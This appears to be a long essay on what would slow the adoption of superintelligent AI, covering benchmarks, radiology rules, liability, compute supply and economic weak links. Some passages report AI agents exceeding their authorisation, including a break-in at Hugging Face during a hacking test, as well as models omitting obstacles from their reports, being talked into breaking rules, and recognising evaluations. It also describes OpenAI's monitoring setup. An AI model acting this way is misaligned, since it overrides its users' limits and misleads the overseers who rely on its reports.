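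### How often AI finishes a job

Tests of whether AI can complete office work also help answer this question, because no manager or legal department can delay a test. OSWorld 2.0, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong published in June 2026, has 108 computer tasks, such as submitting an expense claim or filling in a visa form. According to Epoch AI, a skilled person typically needs about 1.6 hours per task. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and an AI completes the task only if it passes all of them.

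The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. Its partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed, was 54.8 percent.

Later scores are higher, but few are comparable. Snorkel AI helped with the benchmark, and its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same settings, with 31.4 and 44.3 percent of tasks completed, without explaining the difference. Steel, a website that tracks benchmark results, identifies the lower figure as Snorkel's own independent run, so it is the safer one to use. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but Steel notes that this is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so it is not the share of tasks Astra completed.

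Opus 4.8's failures were very unevenly spread across tasks. It completed one task in five and earned about 43 percent of the credit on the rest. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8 percent, it would have completed about one task in eleven million. As with Narayanan's two agents, this unevenness helps a firm only if the firm can predict which tasks the AI will finish.

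Snorkel AI reports that the best agents complete almost none of the longest tasks. They lose track of what changes while they work, then repeat earlier steps or follow an outdated plan. This resembles the weakness Patel describes, since an employee who forgot what happened an hour ago would also learn little from a month on the job.

A simple model shows why length matters so much. If an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its chance of finishing a task is

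p = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which it succeeds half the time. With an h of ten hours, the AI would complete 80 percent of tasks that take 3.2 hours, but it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about nine minutes. An AI can therefore seem ready for a full day's work when a cautious firm could rely on it only for a few minutes at a time.

Newer models also struggle on tests that more closely resemble particular jobs. The best scores Snorkel AI lists are 30.5 percent on insurance underwriting with incomplete evidence, 25.1 percent on financial work and 46 percent on legal work. Test designers usually choose tasks that are hard for current models, so these scores understate how much routine work AI could do. But they still suggest that weak capability is part of the reason insurers haven't handed their underwriting over to AI.

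### When checking takes longer than it saves

An AI that completes a fifth of its tasks may save no time at all, because someone has to find out which fifth. If a person needs c minutes to check each attempt, and has to do the task herself in t minutes whenever the AI fails, her expected time per task is

c + (1 − p) × t

where p is the share of tasks the AI completes. With 96 minutes for the task, as in OSWorld 2.0, and an assumed 20 minutes for checking:

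| Tasks the AI completes | Human minutes per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 96 | None |
| 31.4% | 86 | 11% |
| 44.3% | 73 | 23% |
| 95% | 25 | 74% |
| 100% | 20 | 79% |

Under these assumptions, a firm lost nothing by not using the best model of June 2026 for such work. The firm breaks even when p equals c/t, which is 21 percent here, and gains quickly as models improve beyond that point. So adoption could stay low for years and then rise sharply, even if no organisation became faster.

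The calculation leaves out some of the benefit, since a person can often use half-finished work and can avoid giving the AI tasks it does badly. It also leaves out the cost of mistakes that the checker misses. The last row is the most relevant to superintelligence, because the remaining 20 minutes depend only on how much the firm trusts the AI.

### People who do the same work

Weak capability can't explain why people who do the same job and can buy the same models use AI so differently. "Exposure" scores estimate how much of a job AI could do. According to Equitable Growth, some of these scores explain about half of the variation in AI use between occupations, but they are poor at predicting whether a particular person uses it. Some workers use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference.

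Experience seems to explain more. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. This may be because learning to use AI takes effort, or because the people with the most to gain started first. Either way, many workers could probably get more out of today's models than they do.

Differences between jobs suggest that rules also affect adoption. Exposure scores predict that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8 percent do. The researchers point out that such occupations handle sensitive records. By contrast, 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about double the predicted share. When workers have some freedom over how they work, they often seem to find uses that the scores didn't account for.

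The reasons firms give for not using AI are harder to interpret. The Independent Tribune, a local newspaper, reports that about 63 percent of the North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI say it doesn't apply to their work. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists lack of knowledge about AI as the second most common reason. A roofer who says AI doesn't apply to his work may be right, because it can't lay tiles, but an accountant who says so probably hasn't looked into it.

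### Small firms as a test

Small firms don't seem to use AI more deeply than large ones, which suggests that internal politics isn't the main obstacle to adoption, since the owner of a two-person shop needs no committee's approval. In the McKinsey survey, the share of smaller companies scaling agents was flat at 22 percent while large companies pulled ahead, although a company with revenue of $900 million counts as small there. Bonney and colleagues likewise find that firms with at least 250 employees are more likely to use AI than smaller ones.

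Even keen small firms rarely hand over whole procedures to AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. The share using AI rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 86 percent in 2026, but only 18 percent of the users had fully integrated it into core operations. These owners are probably more ambitious than most, so the figure for all small businesses is likely lower. In the survey MHL News describes, 6 percent of small-business workers who used AI let it run procedures with minimal human involvement.

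But small firms employ few engineers, and only about one in ten of the workers in that survey had an offer of formal AI training. A large firm also gains more from automating a procedure because it repeats the procedure more often, just as AT&T gained more from automatic switches in big cities. The comparison is evidence against internal politics as the main obstacle, but it doesn't show whether the obstacle is weak AI or a shortage of expertise. This distinction may not matter much for superintelligence, which would be more capable and could also supply the expertise. That fits Krueger's view better than Narayanan and Kapoor's.

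### What firms expect

Firms have been fairly good at predicting whether they would use AI. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), around 9 percent of American firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use it within six months, and actual use at the end of June was close to that. In the first months of 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 20 to 23 percent expected to be using AI six months later.

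Companies have been worse at predicting how much AI would change them. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their company's workforce within a year, but only 14 percent reported a reduction in 2026. Even so, 39 percent now expect one in the coming year. A manager can plan to start using AI, but a smaller workforce depends on the AI working and the organisation changing.

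Executives in the four-country study were more cautious. @IT reports that they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over three years, and that 60 percent of firms expected no effect on productivity. These executives used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week, and 28 percent didn't use it, so many of them may know little about what it can do. They were also presumably thinking of something like today's AI, so their forecasts are weak evidence of what they would do with a superintelligence.

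### What each answer would mean for superintelligence

The share of work hours in which people use AI equals the share of work AI could usefully help with, multiplied by the share of that work people actually use it for. Very different pairs of numbers could produce today's 6.3 percent. The pairs below are invented, and the last column assumes that a superintelligence could help with everything while people's willingness to use it stayed the same.

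| Main limit today | Work AI could help with | Share of that where people use it | Use with superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 10% | 63% | 63% |
| Organisations and habits | 63% | 10% | 10% |

If the first row is right, superintelligence would remove most of the obstacle on the day it arrived, so today's low figure is almost no guide to how quickly it would spread. If the second row is right, use would rise only to 10 percent unless superintelligence also made people more willing to use AI. It might well do so by being easier to install and more profitable, but that would take longer than releasing a model.

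The tasks that AI already does well give some idea of the second number. Equitable Growth reports that 61 percent of workers who read documents for technical information use AI to do it, as do about the same share of those who prepare research reports. These are the highest rates for any task, and they probably overstate how much of the work AI does because they count people rather than hours. But they are much closer to the first row than to the second, and workers reached them within four years of ChatGPT's release.

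## Whether law, distrust and developers' caution could hold adoption back

People can use AI freely only if the decision is theirs to make. A radiologist or a judge has less freedom to use AI than most office workers, because laws and insurers determine who may make certain decisions.

Some obstacles are frictions that people would gladly remove, such as a hospital's incompatible databases. Others are refusals, where people choose not to use AI, or not to let others use it, even though it works. One way to tell them apart is to imagine an AI that everybody knew never made mistakes. A hospital would no longer need a long trial before using it. But a patient who wanted to hear a diagnosis from a person would still want that, and a parliament that thought only people should send others to prison would keep its law against letting AI do so.

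Many obstacles are a mixture of the two. Legislators may require a licence because they fear mistakes, and better AI weakens that reason. But somebody still has to repeal the law, and licence holders will probably object. Refusals are also sometimes justified. Krier, who thinks institutions will slow AI down, writes in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that their contested and uneven adaptation is "often a feature, not a bug".

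### Ten years of predictions about radiologists

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans. He has since withdrawn his prediction, according to Prospect. The prediction seemed reasonable at the time because scans are digital and reading them is largely a matter of recognising patterns. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a free model from 2017 that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists and took less than a second per scan.

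Many such tools are now on sale. Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology.

Yet the United States has more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. There were about 37,500 in 2025, according to a study cited in WFTV's *Are radiologists in demand?*. Eadicicco reports that radiology employment is officially forecast to grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Radiologists' average income reached $520,000 in 2025, over 48 percent more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models and has 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016.

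The tools' weakness explains much of this. Most look for one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a day. Mousa reports that their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital, and that one model mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to sort real findings from false ones. A superintelligence would have none of these weaknesses, so most of radiology's first decade with AI is poor evidence about how long people would resist an AI that worked.

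### Payment, approval and insurance

Payment rules once led American hospitals to adopt a tool faster than its results justified. In 1998, the FDA approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. From 2001, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010, they used it on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer, and Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. A government could presumably speed up hospitals' adoption of superintelligence in the same way.

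The FDA has much stricter rules for software that reads scans without a doctor, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. If a doctor will still read the scan and sign the report, the maker only has to show that its product matches one already on the market. Otherwise, the maker must also prove that the software will refuse any scan it can't judge reliably.

A maker that retrains its model needs a new approval from the FDA. This would be awkward for an AI that learns on the job, an ability Patel considers essential for replacing workers. A hospital might have to use an approved version that had stopped learning because it couldn't legally use a better one. The FDA could solve this by approving the way a model learns, but it would have to be confident that the learning was safe.

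Approval also does not settle who pays for mistakes. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Mousa reports that insurers' contracts now often cover a reading by software only if a licensed physician has reviewed it. Few hospitals could afford to let software sign reports without that coverage.

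The maker of IDx-DR, a program that checks diabetics' eyes without a doctor, promises to compensate clinics for the program's errors if they follow the approved instructions. The developer of a superintelligence could make the same offer, so liability need not block adoption for long. However, a flaw in an AI that every hospital used could produce more claims than the developer could pay.

### The rest of a radiologist's job

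A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. A commenter on Mousa's article doubts that this is still typical, because many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images.

If the figure is right, an AI that read every image instantly would let a radiologist handle at most 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many scans. Demand for scans could easily grow that much. Between 2000 and 2008, while American hospitals were replacing film with digital images, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60 percent. If demand rose by the same amount again, hospitals would need about 2 percent more radiologists, even with AI reading every image.

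This protects radiologists only from AI limited to reading images. A superintelligence could also check whether a scan was necessary, explain the result to the surgeon and teach trainees, although some patients and surgeons would still prefer to talk to a person.

### Whether AI may read a scan alone

Some hospital managers already want to use AI more than the rules allow. According to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that they could replace many radiologists with AI if regulation permitted it. AI would read the images first, and radiologists would check only those it marked as abnormal. A French report, *Le PDG du plus grand réseau hospitalier public des USA se dit*, adds that he asked other hospital heads why they shouldn't press New York State to change its rules. The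 head of a small Brooklyn hospital that is short of money said it would transform her situation. So the prospect of savings can lead managers of even public hospitals to push for adoption, without pressure from competitors.

Radiologists were much less keen. One predicts in Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* that AI-only readings would immediately harm and kill patients. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, a trade-press opinion piece, argues that the risk would move to patients. Radiologists want to protect their jobs and hospital heads need to balance budgets, so it would be unwise to take either group's word for what AI can do.

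The evidence cited in the debate was also narrower than it first seemed. David Lubarsky, another hospital head on the panel, said that when AI cleared a woman not at high risk, it was wrong in only about 3 cases in 10,000. Rad AI, which sells radiology software, reports in its post *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* that he later complained of being misrepresented, as he had meant only low-risk patients with essentially clear scans.

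Such a low error rate is also less impressive when few of the patients are ill. If 50 in every 10,000 women had cancer, a program that cleared everyone would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000. A program that wrongly cleared 3 of those 50 would have found the other 47. That may be very good, but the hospital would also need to know how many healthy women the program called back.

A superintelligence would settle the dispute over AI's accuracy in radiology. New York's rules would then be the main obstacle to adoption, and some of the people who run hospitals there already want to change them. It isn't yet possible to tell from radiology how long such rules would last, because the quality of the current AI is still disputed.

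### Rules that keep a person in the decision

About a fifth of employed Americans, including nurses, teachers, lawyers and electricians, hold an occupational licence. Laws also regulate particular decisions, whoever makes them.

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Developers' duties include documenting these systems, managing their risks and letting people oversee them. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to safety law. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone is narrower than the EU's rules.

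These rules leave AI free to do most of the work. If a personnel officer needs ten hours to review an employee's record before a dismissal, AI could prepare the case and leave her half an hour to decide. AI would then do 95 percent of the work, and the firm would still comply with a law that only required a person to decide. Similarly, a doctor could sign a report that AI had written. A compulsory signature can therefore preserve a profession's legal position even if AI takes over most of its work.

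The signature may not protect the public very well either. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, breast-screening specialists who used computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68 percent. Many of those with prompts seem to have assumed that an unmarked film showed no cancer. Legislators who learned of such results might abolish the signature as a formality, or they might require a doctor to read each film before seeing the AI's answer, which would slow adoption far more than a signature.

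### Developers that hold models back

A developer can also refuse to sell an AI that customers want. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it kept the model's most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had classed Astra as its first model with "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning it could potentially break into well-protected systems through unknown weaknesses without step-by-step help. OpenAI also said Astra came meaningfully close to AGI, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026).

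Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at keeping to what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, so customers waited less than two months for a replacement. The new model cost developers 20 percent less per token than GPT-6 Astra.

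Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and the engine that runs its JavaScript. GPT-6.2 Astra managed to run code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default restrictions on cybersecurity help, and it admits that the new model is less useful than the old one even for security work that the company permits.

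OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, Sol, before it had solved every problem. In early tests, both were easier to talk into breaking their rules than GPT-6 Astra, and their reports on their work more often left out obstacles. OpenAI adjusted when the models refuse requests, said it was investigating the omissions, and released both models a few days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public. The timing may be a coincidence, but OpenAI would have lost customers if it had delayed the release for long.

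The same pressure would limit how long one developer could withhold a superintelligence. If its closest rival was six months behind and willing to sell, the public would wait about six months. A longer delay would require an agreement between developers or a law that applied to all of them.

A developer might keep the superintelligence for its own research in the meantime, but OpenAI has put some obstacles in the way of even internal use. GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach its "high" threshold for helping to improve AI. Before using the model more widely internally, OpenAI studied its behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. It had also paused training of its most capable models, and resumed only after cutting off those models' internet access. These steps took weeks or months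 rather than years.

### Customers after the incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Firms might have responded by giving agents less access to their systems, but the surveys of American workers and firms can't show whether they did, because the latest figures are from the second quarter, before the break-in. It doesn't seem to have put investors off. By November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though investors may have expected customers to hesitate for a while and then return.

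OpenAI's advertising suggests that customers worry about keeping AI under control. It tells firms that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test of office tasks where an AI might delete data or expose confidential information. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with tasks that were difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

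This wouldn't completely reassure a cautious firm. If the test had 100 cases, a model with a true failure rate of about 3 percent could still pass them all. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, disappointed OpenAI on the same quality, so a firm can't assume that each new model will be at least as obedient as the last.

How much an incident should matter to a firm depends on what it lets its AI do. Suppose a manager thinks that, on the job where AI saves $90,000 a year, there is a 1 percent chance each year that it will cause $5 million of damage. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the AI is still worth using. If an incident makes her double her estimate to 2 percent, the expected loss rises to $100,000 and she should stop using it. A firm that only uses AI to draft letters has much less to lose and would probably keep using it.

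### Changing the law or going round it

In *The real AI deploys itself*, Krueger accepts that distrust and regulation could slow adoption, but he doesn't expect them to be enough. He points out that AI companies can use their technology first, so anyone trying to slow adoption has to catch up. He suggests that companies could overcome resistance by using AI lobbyists and by breaking rules first, as Uber did.

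Lobbying can work. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million on a campaign to keep treating their California drivers as contractors, and about 59 percent of voters supported them. AI that argues better than champion debaters would presumably make such campaigns more effective. Still, California later restricted the firing of workers by AI, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered there.

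Professions can lobby too, and they may want AI as a tool while opposing it as a replacement. In *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference*, Southwick (2026) reports that the head of the American Medical Association says AI won't replace doctors but doctors must accept using it. If legislators adopt that view, AI could spread quickly through medicine while the law still required a doctor for every diagnosis.

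Uber's record is more mixed than Krueger suggests. Breaking the rules helped it grow, but many governments still made it obey them. Uber ignored an order to stop operating in San Francisco in 2010, and California created a legal category for it in 2013. But in 2015 a German court banned its service with unlicensed drivers, and France made it suspend a similar one. Uber continued in Germany with licensed drivers. It left Denmark in 2017 after a new law required taxi meters.

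A hospital would also be taking a much bigger risk than an Uber passenger. If it let AI read scans illegally, it could lose its licence, its insurance and its payments from Medicare. Firms with that much to lose are unlikely to join a campaign of disobedience.

Patients could easily consult AI without going through a doctor, since anyone can give a chatbot a copy of a scan and ask what it shows. If millions of people did this and the answers were good, doctors would lose much of their control over medical advice without any change in the law. They would keep control over prescriptions and operations for longer, because a patient can't get those from a chatbot.

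Governments may also relax their rules to compete with one another. The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI is some evidence of this. The European Commission said the technical standards weren't ready, but it also presented the changes as a way to help European businesses compete. The law that postponed the duties also bans AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. So governments can loosen rules that burden businesses while adding others that the public strongly supports.

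Public opposition can keep a technology out for decades even while foreign competitors use it, as it has with genetically modified crops in Europe. American farmers began planting these crops widely in 1996 and now grow them on more than 90 percent of their corn and soybean land. EU farmers are still allowed to grow only one type, a corn planted mainly in Spain. Europe could do without the crops because they were only moderately better than conventional ones and it could import modified soybeans for animal feed. A country that refused superintelligence would give up far more, and its losses would grow as other countries found new uses for the technology.

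Rivalry between countries would put the most pressure on rules about work that firms can buy from abroad. If one country banned AI from designing bridges, its builders could order AI designs from another country, unless the ban also covered imports. Medical work is harder to send elsewhere. An American radiologist generally needs a licence in the patient's state, so a New York hospital can't avoid the state's rules by sending its scans to Texas.

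### Whether people would trust a more capable AI sooner

A more capable AI would make fewer mistakes, which is a reason to trust it with more work. It could also do more damage if it did go wrong, especially if people had given it access to more systems. The expected loss depends on both, as these invented figures show:

| AI and its access | Chance of serious harm per year | Damage | Expected loss per year |
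|---|---|---|---|
| Today's agent, one department | 1% | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Superintelligence, one department | 0.1% | $5 million | $5,000 |
| Superintelligence, whole company | 0.1% | $500 million | $500,000 |

A company that trusted superintelligence with its bookkeeping might therefore still refuse to let it run everything. OpenAI showed similar caution in 2026 when it called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows people's intentions, but also put tighter restrictions on what it could do. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman: "At this level of capability, safety has to become our top priority."

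Greater capability also makes tests of trustworthiness harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than earlier models of recognising when OpenAI was evaluating it. An AI that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. A superintelligence could probably recognise almost any test, so a regulator would learn less from its perfect score than from a weaker model's.

The regulator could rely more on how the AI behaved in real use, starting with jobs where mistakes would be easy to correct. A year of good bookkeeping would be some evidence that the AI was honest, but weak evidence about what it would do with control of a power grid. Governments could reasonably allow it to do most office work within months and still keep it away from systems like power grids for years.

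## Whether computing power and physical work would limit adoption

Even a firm that wants superintelligence and has permission to use it needs chips to run it. For work like laying bricks or changing bandages, it also needs robots, or people who will follow the AI's instructions.

### How many AI workers existing chips could run

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough chips to run about 7 million AI workers, with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. One AI worker means enough computing power to do as much as a person does in an eight-hour day, on tasks that AI can already do.

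OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It used about 480,000 of these to run models and the rest for training and experiments. From this and from the number of messages that people send to ChatGPT, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models handled about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then used two assumptions to convert tokens into days of human work:

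| Assumption | Tokens per human working day | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| People think at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of a programmer's work | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |

The estimate of 7 million combines the two. An older method divides OpenAI's computing power by a guess at the human brain's, and gives about 100,000.

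Casey Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, calculates that an H100 chip does about an hour of expert work in half an hour, again on tasks that models can already do. A chip that ran all day would then do 48 hours of work, as much as six people working eight-hour days, and OpenAI's 480,000 chips would match about 2.9 million people. This is less than half of Epoch AI's figure but well within its range.

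Seven million AI workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the world has over 3 billion workers. OpenAI is also only one of several companies with many chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs (the AI chips it makes with Google) equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At OpenAI's ratio of about 15 AI workers per H100, those TPUs could run another 29 million AI workers if none of the chips were used for training.

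### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Suppose that most of the world's cognitive work would take a billion AI workers. The next table shows how long OpenAI's chips alone would take to reach that number from October 2025, at each growth rate:

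| AI workers in October 2025 | Years at 4.6-fold growth | Years at 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| 7 million | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 300 million | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Other companies' chips would shorten the wait. But a superintelligence might need more computing power than GPT-5 for the same hour of work. If it needed ten times as much, that would add a year and a half to the wait at the faster growth rate and nearly two and a half years at the slower one. A shortage of chips could delay full adoption by several years, but probably not by decades unless growth slowed sharply.

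A limited supply of fast memory could slow adoption. An AI agent on a long task has to keep rereading what has already happened, so a chip's memory speed often matters more than its calculating speed. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips use, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

Electricity is another constraint. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. With 15 AI workers per chip, each worker would use roughly 100 watts, so a billion of them would need about 100 gigawatts, or a fifth of average American power generation. Newer chips do more work per watt, but a more demanding AI would use more power.

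Connecting new supply to the grid is also slow. Developers of American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection about five years earlier. Some data centres avoid this wait by generating their own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

The supply of computing power also differs between countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in northern China, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A bank in Shanghai might have to wait longer than one in New York, even if both were equally eager to adopt superintelligent AI.

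### What a shortage would do to prices

If there were too few chips for everyone who wanted a superintelligence, the price would rise until some of them gave up. Suppose that there is enough computing power for 32 million AI workers, which is what OpenAI would have after a year of 4.6-fold growth, and that buyers value them as follows:

| Use | AI workers wanted | Value of each per year |
|---|---|---|
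| Research and engineering | 10 million | $200,000 |
| Software, law and accounting | 50 million | $100,000 |
| Clerical work | 300 million | $20,000 |

Of the 32 million AI workers, 10 million would go to research and engineering and 22 million to software, law and accounting. Employers in those last three fields would want 50 million, so they would bid the price of an AI worker up to about $100,000, even if running one cost only $10,000. After another year of 4.6-fold growth, there would be enough computing power for 147 million AI workers. The shortage would then be in clerical work, and the price would fall to about $20,000.

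This changes the earlier payback calculation, in which an AI did a $100,000 job for $10,000 a year. If the AI instead cost $100,000 a year, the firm would save nothing and have good reason not to adopt it. If the price fell to $20,000 the following year, the firm would recover a $30,000 switching cost in four and a half months. Until the shortage eased, slow adoption would be weak evidence of whether the firm was willing to change.

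Scarce computing power would go first to the jobs for which buyers pay the most per unit of computing, and these are not always the best-paid jobs. If a $200,000 lawyer's work needs ten times as much computing as a $50,000 translator's, a chip's owner earns more by using it to translate. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power is scarce. In the model, computing power is worth most at the beginning, and firms automate each group of workers' tasks in order, starting with those that need the least computing.

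AI developers would also compete with their customers for chips. OpenAI already used more than half of its computing power for training and experiments in 2025. A laboratory with a superintelligence might gain more by using it for research than by renting it to an insurer. High prices would eventually lead manufacturers to make more chips, but the first adopters would probably be the laboratories and a few rich industries.

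### Weak links

Even unlimited computing power might not make the economy much richer if other work stayed scarce. That work could be a weak link, meaning an input that limits total output however abundant the other inputs become. For example, a builder with a thousand architects and one bricklayer will not finish many houses.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If it is anywhere below 1, the economy needs some of both.

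Take an economy that depends equally on two kinds of work. A is the amount of work of the kind that AI can do, and H is the amount that only people can do. With an elasticity of 0.5,

output = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/H)

A and H both start at 1, so output starts at 1. If AI increases A tenfold and H stays at 1, output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.82. If A increases a hundredfold, output rises to about 1.98. As A grows without limit, output approaches 2.

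Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If AI supplies unlimited amounts of work that makes up a share s of the economy, and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The result depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity | Software (2% of the economy) | All cognitive work (a third) | Half of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
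| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8 times |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 in their forecasts. Others use much higher values. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an estimate based on how well remote work replaced in-person work during the pandemic. It considers a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce, which would raise output by a factor of 1.5 to 3 with an elasticity of 0.5, and by a factor of 300 with an elasticity of 10. This range is too wide for anyone to predict the gain in output with much confidence.

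The formula measures how much adoption would raise output, not how quickly adoption would happen. In the first example, output would nearly double over however long offices took to hand all their cognitive work to AI, whether that was one year or thirty. A single firm can also gain a lot from adoption when the economy as a whole gains little. An insurer could save $90,000 a year on a claims handler even if a shortage of plumbers limited output elsewhere in the economy.

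Weak links could still affect the speed of adoption indirectly. If cognitive work took a shrinking share of spending, as in Cowen's argument, AI companies would gain less from persuading the last reluctant offices to adopt AI and more from automating physical work.

The two-input example assumes that H never changes. If everyone who used to do the cognitive half moved to the other half, H would double and unlimited A would raise output fourfold. But moving could take workers a long time. In an interview with Epoch AI, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who has to become a plumber. Her training would be worth almost nothing in the new job, and she might be unemployed for a long time first.

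### Whether the weak links would last

Restrepo argues that the weak links would eventually disappear. He assumes that AGI can do any work, including physical work through machines, if it has enough computing power. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else it becomes ever more expensive. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality, literature and judging court cases, can stay the same size without limiting growth.

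Suppose AI did all the office work and people did all the energy production. As computing power grew, office work would become abundant while energy stayed scarce. Energy workers' wages would rise until it was profitable to use some of the computing power to do their jobs too. The same would happen with every other bottleneck, after which output would grow in proportion to computing power. In the two-input example, AI would then add to both H and A, and doubling both doubles output.

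The model describes where the economy ends up as computing power grows without limit, but not how long it takes to get there. It leaves out the meetings, approvals and lawsuits that might delay a firm. When computing power is plentiful, firms in the model automate each kind of work as soon as AI can do it. So the model is a good answer to the claim that weak links must limit growth forever, but it can't show that superintelligence would spread quickly. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

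Jones and Tonetti give dates in a paper they mark as preliminary. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, incomes in 2060 would be only 13 percent higher than at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth would approach 10 percent a year by 2040 and incomes would become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth won't speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti's dates are based on past rates of automation, which they measured partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. An AI that could do every job at once might not follow that pattern, so the dates are weak evidence about superintelligence.

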